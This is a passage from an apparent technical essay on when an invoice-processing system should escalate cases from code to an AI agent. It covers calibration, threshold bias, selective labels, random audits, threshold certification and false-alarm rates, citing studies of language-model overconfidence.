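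A trigger that escalates only when the program crashes is cruder, because it in effect gives every crash a p of 0 and every other case a p of 1. It therefore misses any case in which the code returns a wrong result that looks valid. Suppose a supplier quotes and bills in Canadian dollars, and the company's import function drops the currency code. Because the same function reads both the order and the invoice as US dollars, the three-way match of price, quantity and receipt passes. No exception occurs, and the company overpays on every line.

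A calibrated score can still miss such errors. In the earlier table, the code kept 97,000 invoices, of which 100 should have gone to the agent. If all 97,000 passed every check, they all have the same score, and a calibrated score would be 96,900/97,000, or about 0.999. The code would still pay all 100 bad invoices. Changing the escalation threshold wouldn't help, because invoices with the same score would all be escalated together. Sending all 97,000 to the agent at $4.50 each would cost $436,500 a day, while 100 errors at $50 each cost $5,000. The company needs a check that separates the 100 from the rest, such as one that compares the currency on the original document with that of the supplier's bank account.

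### What a constant bias costs

Suppose the score is always ten points too high. The program should escalate when p is below 0.91, but it sees p + 0.10, so it escalates only when p is below 0.81. An invoice with p = 0.85 scores 0.95 and stays in the code, at an expected cost of $7.50 instead of $4.50. (A score can't exceed 1, so the bias has to shrink as p approaches 1, but the code should keep those invoices anyway.)

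If every score is ten points too low, no invoice can score above 0.90, so the program sends them all to the agent. For an invoice with p = 0.99, that costs $4.50 on average instead of $0.50.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the general result. If a score has a constant bias μ, a program that intends to use the threshold τ* in effect uses τ* − μ, and the expected cost rises with the size of μ in either direction. Their proof asks what happens when the threshold τ moves up slightly. The program then escalates the cases that lie right at τ, and pays the cost of escalation, c_e, instead of the expected cost of an error, (1 − τ)L. The expected cost therefore changes at the rate

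C′(τ) = f(τ) × [c_e − (1 − τ)L]

where f(τ) measures how many cases lie at τ. The bracket is negative below the best threshold and positive above it, so every step away from the best threshold, up or down, adds cost. In the paper, c_e is the cost of a person's time. For the invoice agent it becomes the $4.50 expected cost of escalating, and the rest of the proof stays the same.

The amount wasted depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. If 5,000 of the day's invoices are spread evenly between p = 0.81 and p = 0.91, wrongly keeping one wastes between nothing and $5, or $2.50 on average, so a ten-point bias wastes $12,500 a day. With a 20-point bias and the same density of invoices, the code wrongly keeps 10,000 and wastes an average of $5 on each, so doubling the bias quadruples the waste to $50,000. An invoice that scores 0.60 when p is really 0.30 does no harm, because it goes to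 the agent either way. A team with few labelled cases should use them to check the scores around the threshold.

### An experiment on when models escalate

A constant bias is easy to correct once someone knows its size. The experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggests that the biases of language models vary and occur together with a badly placed threshold.

The tasks came from five datasets of human decisions. The eight models predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Most also took a side test on whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The models learned how accurate the evidence was from a signal, a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule. For example, lenders had approved 91% of applications from people with a credit score above 700. Most conditions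 used 250 scenarios.

The models' implicit thresholds, which ran from 53% to over 100%, come from prompts that stated how accurate the evidence was. The researchers then removed that statement, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases without the statement, and also 30% when told that the evidence was 85% accurate, they took 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

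GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low in one group of loan applications to 27 points too high in one group of comments. No single correction would fix both. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and an escalation threshold above 100%, so its two faults partly offset each other. Correcting only its overconfidence would make it escalate even more.

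The method is indirect and assumes that a model responds to its own sense of accuracy as it does to a number in the prompt. Some models escalated more, not less, as the stated accuracy rose over part of the range. The 201 cases are good evidence that models' escalations don't track their accuracy, but weaker evidence about what any model believes.

With the signal back in place, the researchers also tested stating the costs and adding reasoning one at a time. The table gives the share of correct decisions when an error costs four times as much as an escalation:

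| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not improve Qwen3.5-9B's decisions because the model made better predictions but also escalated less. Fine-tuning it to write out the cost calculation brought correct decisions to essentially 100%, even on the film dataset, which was not used in training.

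Without the signal, the fine-tuned model's score fell to about 84%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, that was too high. When the ratio of error cost to escalation cost was just above one or very large, the invented figures rarely changed the decision. At the ratio of four, where the threshold lies close to those figures, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right.

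All these models escalated to a person, so an engineer can't copy the thresholds into a system that escalates to an agent. A model might choose differently if the prompt offered an agent instead of a person, and the best threshold would differ too, since agents make mistakes. The miscalibration is more likely to remain, because a model's estimate of its own accuracy doesn't depend on who takes the case next.

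Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also locate the fault mainly in the estimates. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, which was the right number. Its profit rose because it became more cautious, although it got no better at telling feasible contracts from infeasible ones.

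### Wrong numbers and wrong order

A score can have the wrong values but still put the cases in the right order, or it can get the order itself wrong. Take four $50 invoices and two faulty scores:

| Invoice | True p | Inflated score | Misordered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The right decision is to escalate C and D, for a total expected cost of $12.50. With the inflated score and a threshold of 0.91, the code keeps all four, at a cost of $31.00. Raising the threshold to 0.96, or rescaling the scores so that 0.96 becomes 0.91, fixes this.

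With the misordered score, the program escalates A and B and keeps the two bad invoices, C and D, at a cost of $36.50. No threshold can escalate C and D without also escalating A and B, because C and D have the highest scores. The best choice is to escalate all four for $18.00, which means ignoring the score.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that calibration can't help here if it preserves the order of the scores, as many methods do. A classifier that keeps the highest-scoring 80% of cases will keep the same 80% after calibration, with the same errors. They compare classifiers with a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. If the code is right on 95% of invoices, a perfect ranking would let it keep exactly those invoices and make no mistakes. Order-preserving calibration doesn't bring a classifier any closer to that ideal.

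Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In tests on three neural networks that sort photographs into 100 categories, it made the confidence figures much more accurate but barely improved the choice of which photographs to classify. With more than two categories, it can reorder some cases, so its effect on that choice is not always zero. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because their disagreements contain information that a single network's confidence lacks. Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every case in a band the same score, which erases any order within the band.

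The proof applies when the classifier keeps a fixed share of cases. If a company instead fixes the threshold at 0.91 because of its costs, rescaling changes which invoices escalate, and rescaling the inflated score saved $18.50 on four invoices. So the importance of calibration depends on how the company uses the score. A company that always sends the lowest-scoring 3% of invoices to the agent needs only the order, but one that works out a threshold from costs needs real probabilities, especially if each invoice has its own threshold. To choose between escalating a $20 invoice that scores 0.84 and a $5,000 invoice that scores 0.94, it has to know how likely an error is at each score.

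A company can test for a poor ranking by training a second model on past cases to predict which invoices the code gets wrong, using everything known about each one. If the second model predicts errors better than the existing score does, the score leaves out information the company already has. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, only the methods that improved the ranking produced models that could reliably predict their own errors.

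### Calibration in recent models and agents

Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) found no calibration metrics in the technical reports of major releases since GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most available measurements come from outside researchers, and three from 2026 concern agents.

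*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked the same underlying models to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) asked agents 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, three times each, and recorded their confidence in the answers.

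| Model | Points by which confidence exceeded success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38–41 | Suvarna and colleagues |
| Tmax-9B | 22–24 | Suvarna and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | 13–15 | Suvarna and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-sol (answers at 90% confidence or more) | 16–17 | Sánchez |
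| Claude Fable 5 (answers at 90% confidence or more) | 0–5 | Sánchez |

The tasks differ too much to rank the models, but almost every error is toward overconfidence. When the model that handles a case first is overconfident, it misses escalations. In the document test, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90% when the folder held only relevant files. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. At that accuracy, keeping a $50 invoice instead of escalating it costs about $8.50 on average, but a system that escalates when confidence is below 0.91 would almost never escalate one. The real gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller, because the grading program sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of how the agent had written them.

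Claude Fable 5 did much better in its top confidence band, where it was right 95% of the time with relevant files only and 89% of the time with distracting files added. When it stated a confidence between 80% and 89%, it was right only about 65% of the time. One overall figure for a model can therefore mislead about the band that contains the threshold.

The results for small models matter most for escalation, because designers choose small models to go first. On one task from Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that larger models had better Brier scores within each family, in a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, slightly better than the one human volunteer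 at 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model of the same generation, scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%.

Rescaling can correct overconfident scores, but it can't improve their ranking, as results from Kaddour and colleagues show. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted that 73% of its fixes were correct, and 35% were. When the researchers fitted a curve from its predictions to the actual outcomes, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the original predictions had an AUROC of 0.58, barely above chance, and a fitted curve of this kind preserves their order. After the correction, nearly every fix gets a score near 35%. These scores are accurate on average, but they give an engineer little help in deciding which fixes to check.

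Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the fix was correct, also reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad fixes, so the change only rescaled them. For Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell by 16 points on bad fixes and 8 on good ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. A trigger needs this kind of improvement in telling bad fixes from good ones, but with only 100 tasks, it could be due to chance.

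In some tasks, confidence scores fail even to rank answers by their chance of being correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on judging an author's age from their writing. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong. The task is narrow and unusual, but confidence may be similarly uninformative when a company gives a model an unfamiliar kind of document. On more ordinary agent tasks, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found stated confidence useful for ranking but too high to use as a probability without correction.

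Newer models show signs of improvement. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models on judging whether a text is faithful to its source, and found that the newer models' verdicts agree better with their stated confidence. This greater consistency doesn't show that they are better calibrated, since a model can be consistently overconfident.

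Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding a small agent when its stated confidence matched the outcome, in text-based simulations of household tasks. The agent became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, with no loss in its success rate. It did not clearly get better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An invoice score with the same strength and weakness could send the agent every scan from a supplier whose scans are hard to read, but it could not pick out the one scan that the code had misread.

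## Learning about cases that were never escalated

A team needs cases with known outcomes to check a score, and a running system provides them mainly for the cases it escalates. When the invoice program escalates an invoice, the agent examines it. If the company also stores the result the code would have produced, it learns whether the escalation was necessary. When the program keeps an invoice, it releases the payment, and usually nobody reviews the invoice afterward. The company can therefore identify needless escalations from its log, but not most of the invoices the program should have escalated. A few of these are discovered in other ways, but a supplier who was overpaid has little reason to report the error.

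### How tuning on the log lowers the threshold

On the company's example day, the program escalates 3,000 invoices, 2,100 of them needlessly, and misses 100 with errors. If one in 20 of the missed errors is ever discovered, the log will show 2,100 needless agent runs and five missed errors. The obvious response is to escalate less, which means lowering the threshold, because the score is the chance that the code is right.

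Suppose the 3,000 escalated invoices form three equal groups by score. The code would get 120 of the 1,000 highest-scoring invoices wrong, 220 of the middle 1,000 and 560 of the lowest 1,000. At its first review the team stops escalating the highest-scoring group, and at its second it stops escalating the middle one. With an expected cost of $4.50 per escalation and $50 per missed error, the daily figures are:

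| Stage | Escalated | Needless share | Missed, in the log | Missed, in fact | Cost, from the log | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,000 | 70% | 5 | 100 | $13,750 | $18,500 |
| After first review | 2,000 | 61% | 11 | 220 | $9,550 | $20,000 |
| After second review | 1,000 | 44% | 22 | 440 | $5,600 | $26,500 |

According to the log, the team has cut costs by 59%. In fact, costs have risen by 43%.

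A more careful team would have compared error rates with costs. Spending $4.50 to escalate a $50 invoice is worthwhile if the code's error rate is above 9%, and the logged error rate for the highest-scoring group was 12% while the company was still escalating it.

Even this rule tends to lower the threshold over time, because of chance. Suppose the code gets a type of invoice wrong 12% of the time, and 20 cases of that type are escalated each month. The team stops escalating the type after any month in which the observed error rate is below 9%, which means at most one error. There is a 29% chance of this in a given month, and a 98% chance of it happening at least once in a year. Once the team stops, it gets no new verdicts that could correct the mistake. Needless escalation is easier to correct because it keeps producing evidence.

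Insurers face the same problem with fraud, since they can establish it only for claims they investigate, and they usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated an insurer that predicts fraud from two characteristics of a claim and starts with a wrong estimate of how much one of them matters. When the insurer always investigated the riskiest claim, it always chose one with both characteristics at their maximum. It could learn the combined weight of the two characteristics from these claims, but not the weight of each, and after 1,000 investigations its estimates had settled on wrong values. When it instead chose claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk, its estimates settled on the true values.

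### Selective labels and verification bias

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this *the selective labels problem*. Their main example is bail. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to appear, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. The problem also affects current work on AI. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

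Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. It starts from the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because the most outcomes are known for those judges' cases, and works out what would have happened if a model had detained some of them. An invoice company with two offices could do something similar. If one office escalates 5% of its invoices and the other escalates 3% of a similar mix, the first office's log shows what the second is probably missing, though not what the first misses.

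Statistical corrections usually need every kind of case to have some chance of receiving a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because some cases look so clear to the people deciding that they never get a label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs a version of the assumption to produce a single estimate instead of a range. A fixed escalation threshold breaks the assumption, since an invoice that scores above the threshold has no chance of being escalated.

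In medicine the corresponding error is *verification bias*, which arises when mainly the patients with a positive test go on to the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 people screened for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
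|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsies after a normal scan represent 400 people, so the five cancers found among them suggest about 50 in that group. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

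The invoice log also overstates the share of errors the trigger catches. At the start, the trigger appears to catch 900 of 905 known errors, or 99%, but it actually catches 90% of all errors. After the second review, it appears to catch 560 of 582, or 96%, but it actually catches 56%. Experts overlook this bias too. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them.

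### Random audits

The remedy is to review a random share of the invoices that the code didn't escalate. Every unescalated invoice then has a known chance of receiving a label, so the team can estimate how many errors the code is making.

The estimates are less precise than people tend to expect. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen invoices from the day's 97,000 kept ones and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct invoices would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The audit therefore rules out error rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A rate of 1% would mean 970 bad payments a day, almost ten times the 100 in the example. In general, if n randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to audit about 3,000 invoices and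 find no errors.

The same arithmetic applies to rules for moving work from an agent into code. The Azure system requires roughly fifty runs without a failure before it promotes a procedure to pure code, and that record is still consistent with a failure rate of 5.8%.

Small audits also produce unstable estimates. Each error found among the 300 audited invoices stands for about 323 errors among the 97,000. The trigger appears to catch 100% of errors if the audit finds none, 74% if it finds one, and 58% if it finds two. The true figure is 90%, which an audit of this size cannot produce. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study, after correcting for verification bias, reported that a test for cervical cancer caught 100% of cases. A single missed case among the patients examined would have cut that figure to 70%.

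The reviewer has to be more reliable than the agent. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time would dispute about 15 of 300 correct invoices, far more than the one real error the audit might contain. A clerk should therefore recheck whatever the agent disputes.

The main objection to audits is their cost. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) points out that no working fraud system could choose all its investigations at random, because it would catch too little fraud. But audits need only a small share of cases, and that share can differ between groups. The company could review 10% of the invoices that score just above the threshold and 0.2% of the rest, then count each error as 10 in the first group and 500 in the second. This gives the team more evidence about whether to raise the threshold, as long as every invoice has some chance of review.

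Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, worked out what such audits can achieve. They studied a small device that can classify a case itself or send it to an accurate but resource-intensive model. The device receives the right answer only when it sends the case. Their method starts with a set of candidate rules and discards any rule found to be wrong on a case that was sent. When the remaining rules disagree about a case, the device sends it with a fixed probability.

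If that probability is 1%, a faulty rule makes about 100 mistakes on average before the method catches one, and at 10% it makes about 10. A higher probability means fewer mistakes but more unnecessary calls to the expensive model. Gangrade and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. When the probability is set to balance the two, mistakes and unnecessary calls both grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the audits make up a shrinking share of the work.

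### Certifying a threshold

An audit can also support a guarantee, such as "at most 10% of the cases the code keeps are wrong". The team draws n labelled cases from those the code would keep at a given threshold and counts the errors, E. It then calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit, α. The threshold passes if

Σ (from i = 0 to E) C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ γ

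Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n, and γ is the risk the team accepts of certifying a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit. This is an *exact binomial* test. With no errors it reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ γ, which is the calculation behind the 300 invoices. With a limit of 10%, a γ of 5% and 179 cases, the threshold passes if there are at most 11 errors, so the observed error rate can be at most about 6%, well below the limit.

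A team that tests 100 thresholds and picks any that passes has 100 chances of accepting one that passed only by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) avoids this by testing thresholds in a fixed order. It starts with the strictest, which keeps only cases with very high confidence, then lowers the threshold step by step until one fails, and uses the last one that passed.

They applied this to a cascade of language models that judged which of two summaries people would prefer, aiming for 90% agreement with people on the cases the models answered. They chose thresholds from 500 labelled cases and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs. GPT-4 alone, with the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate met the target, did so in only 47.5%. A threshold that only just meets a target on one sample will often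 miss it on the next. Even with the guarantee, the cascade answered 55.7% of cases, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4 alone.

### Many rare exception types

A guarantee about the average can hide a type of case that the code handles badly, so a company may want a separate guarantee for each type. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labelled cases this takes. Its figures assume an error limit of 10%, at most a 5% chance that any guarantee is wrong, and an 80% chance that a given type passes. They count only cases the system handles itself, which for the invoice company are the invoices the code doesn't escalate.

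| Groups | True error rate | Labelled cases per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The increase from 179 to 450 comes from making many guarantees at once. To keep the overall risk of a wrong certificate at 5%, each of 50 groups can have a risk of only 0.1%, so each needs stronger evidence. The number of cases per group grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 50 groups to 500 adds only 150 cases to each.

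The increase from 450 to 13,407 comes from the true error rate being closer to the limit. The margin is five percentage points at a true rate of 5% and one point at 9%. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as Rabanser and Papernot also note, so detecting a margin one fifth as wide takes roughly 25 times as many cases, or almost 30 times by the exact calculation. A team can therefore save far more labels by improving the code until its error rate is well below the limit than by reducing the number of groups.

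Needing this many checks is a serious obstacle for a system with many rare exception types. If one type supplies ten kept invoices a day and a clerk checks them all, 450 cases take 45 days and 13,407 take almost four years. At $12 a check, certifying 50 types costs $270,000 if the error rate is 5% and about $8 million if it is 9%. A 10% limit is also loose for payments. With 50 types and a 1% limit, each type would need 688 checked cases without an error.

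Priye and colleagues found the same difficulty with an agent's tool calls. They tried to certify which of 753 recorded calls by Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model that got 83% of them right, a system could execute without review. When they required 70% of the executed calls to be correct, they could certify every recorded call. When they required 90%, they could certify only 17% of the recorded calls, or 9% if each of four categories of call had its own guarantee.

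When a type has too few cases to certify, a company can escalate all of them. For ten invoices a day at $4.50 each, that costs $45 a day. Escalating them also produces labelled cases, which the company can later use to move the type into code, as the Azure system does. But the company may know just as little about how the agent performs on a rare type, and the agent could do worse than the code.

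### Merging groups

Similar types can share a guarantee, which reduces the labelling required. Merging 50 types into five groups cuts the number of labelled cases needed from 22,500 to 1,435, if every group has an error rate of 5%. However, the guarantee then covers only each group's average error rate. Suppose a group contains 900 domestic invoices with a 4% error rate and 100 foreign-currency invoices with a 40% error rate. The combined rate is 7.6%, so the group meets a 10% limit even though the foreign-currency invoices far exceed it. The guarantee also assumes that the mix stays the same. If foreign-currency invoices rise to a fifth of the group, its error rate becomes 11.2%, which is above the limit.

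Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the risk of relying on an average. When they changed the mix of questions put to a language model, using a single threshold for all questions broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials. Their alternative arranges the groups in a hierarchy and tries the threshold for the most specific group first. It falls back on a broader group if the specific one has no certified threshold or its threshold rejects the case. Groups with fewer than 30 labelled cases get no threshold of their own. In the two main tests, this method broke the limit in none of 500 trials, though by the 3/n rule the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with the single threshold.

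Choosing which groups to merge is also difficult when error rates have to be estimated from limited data. Priye and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the grouping that certifies the most cases. Given the true error rates, it certified 15.7 percentage points more cases than a simple method that makes the groups about equal in size. With estimated error rates, the gain fell to 0.5 points because the program favoured groupings that looked good by chance. In a similar set of simulations, using separate data to propose groupings and to choose between them raised the gain to 6 points. Most of that gain came from choosing on fresh data, and randomly generated groupings did almost as well as carefully constructed ones.

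Some groups should stay separate even if there is a statistical case for merging them. Priye and colleagues give as examples groups that the law defines or that matter for fairness. An invoice company might add sanctioned countries or payments to its own employees. The researchers measured the effect of such restrictions on requests to a digital assistant, which fell into 18 categories that might each need their own guarantee. Forbidding merges across categories reduced the share of requests they could certify by 17 to 25 percentage points. On average, fewer than six of the 18 categories had any certified requests.

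## False alarms, alert fatigue and limited capacity

A trigger that classifies almost every invoice correctly can still send the agent mostly false alarms, because harmless invoices far outnumber the ones that need attention.

### Rare exceptions and false alarms

Suppose the company improves its code until only 100 of the day's 100,000 invoices need the agent, a base rate of 0.1% instead of the 1% used so far. The trigger catches 95% of them. It also has a *false-alarm rate* of 1%, meaning it escalates 1% of the invoices that the code would have handled well enough. The agent receives 95 invoices that need it and 999 that don't, so under 9% of the escalations are correct. At $2 a run, the company spends $2,188 a day, or about $23 for each correct escalation.

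If π is the base rate, d the share of real exceptions caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of escalations that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This share is called *precision*. When π is small, precision depends mostly on f. Raising d from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving f lifts it to 16%. With d fixed at 95%, the figures are:

| False-alarm rate | False escalations a day | Precision | Run cost per exception found |
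|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.9% | $107 |
| 1% | 999 | 8.7% | $23 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% | $4.10 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | $2.21 |

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999; journal version, *Base-Rate Fallacy*, 2000). He imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. Even if the software catches every break-in, its false-alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software more than missed attacks do.

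The ratio of alerts to attacks can be higher at a real site. Yang (2024) reports that monitoring software at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. The center recorded 227 real attacks in the two decades to 2022, or about 11 a year.

Low base rates also lead to many false alarms when a language model does the flagging. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that check the citations in papers. If 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. The ranking of models doesn't depend on the base rate, so a benchmark with many bad citations can still show which model is better, but not how many false alarms a user will get.

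Escalating a $50 invoice has an expected cost of $4.50, so the trigger needs 9% precision to break even. Its precision is 8.7%, so escalating all 1,094 invoices costs $4,923, while leaving them in code would cost $4,750. If an error costs $500 instead, the break-even precision is 5.4% and the same trigger is well worth running.

A cheap second check in code can raise precision before the agent starts. If it passes 90% of the real exceptions and 10% of the false alarms, about 86 real and 100 false cases remain, and the run cost per exception falls to $4.34. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If the same fuel surcharge triggers both checks, the second removes few false alarms.

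*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured a related method in a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. Ordinary code combined weak warning signs about the same person or machine into one risk score. When the code gave less weight to rules that fired often, false alarms fell from 290 to 30 a day, and it still caught 62% of the attacks.

### Alert fatigue among people

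*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention to alarms when most of them are false or unimportant. Hospitals have studied it the longest because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions and records whether they override the warnings.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46% and 96%. But expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate, so a high rate may only mean that doctors recognise false alarms. Demonstrating alert fatigue requires evidence that people respond less as alerts become more numerous or repetitive.

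Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used three and a half years of records to study how 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York responded to about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

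The same study found no decline over time in responses to six newly introduced reminders, which counts against the idea that people simply get used to an alert. But the study was observational, and clinicians who receive more reminders may differ in other ways from those who receive fewer.

Other evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10, but the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports. Frequent and repeated alerts probably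 reduce attention, but the size of the effect in a new setting is unknown.

Security teams report the same problem, but the evidence relies less on measurement. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. However, an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false alarms a significant problem.

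Alahmadi and colleagues explain part of this disagreement by separating false alarms from *benign triggers*, in which a rule correctly detects its target but the activity is legitimate. For example, one interviewee had a customer that apparently sold fold-down tables, and every sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data. The team couldn't switch the rule off, since a real attack might use that command. Most alarms that analysts dismissed were benign triggers, which correspond to needless escalations such as the invoice with a permitted fuel surcharge.

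Ignoring a real alarm can do serious harm. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new security tool had detected the attackers' software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

### The argument that agents do not tire

Having an agent check alarms seems to solve the problem of alert fatigue. The agent would read the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, pick out the real exceptions, and pass only its findings to a person. A false alarm would cost only the small price of a run and do no harm. The company could therefore set the trigger to escalate at the slightest doubt and catch nearly everything.

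Suppose the company does this, and the trigger now catches 99 of the 100 real exceptions but has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The agent's workload rises from 1,094 to 5,094 runs a day.

The claim that agents don't tire is mostly sound if each alarm starts a new session, as it does at Kiro, because the model's context (the text it can take into account) contains nothing from earlier alarms. The claim is less sound for a single long session. Somarouthu reports that long investigations run out of context before anything else goes wrong.

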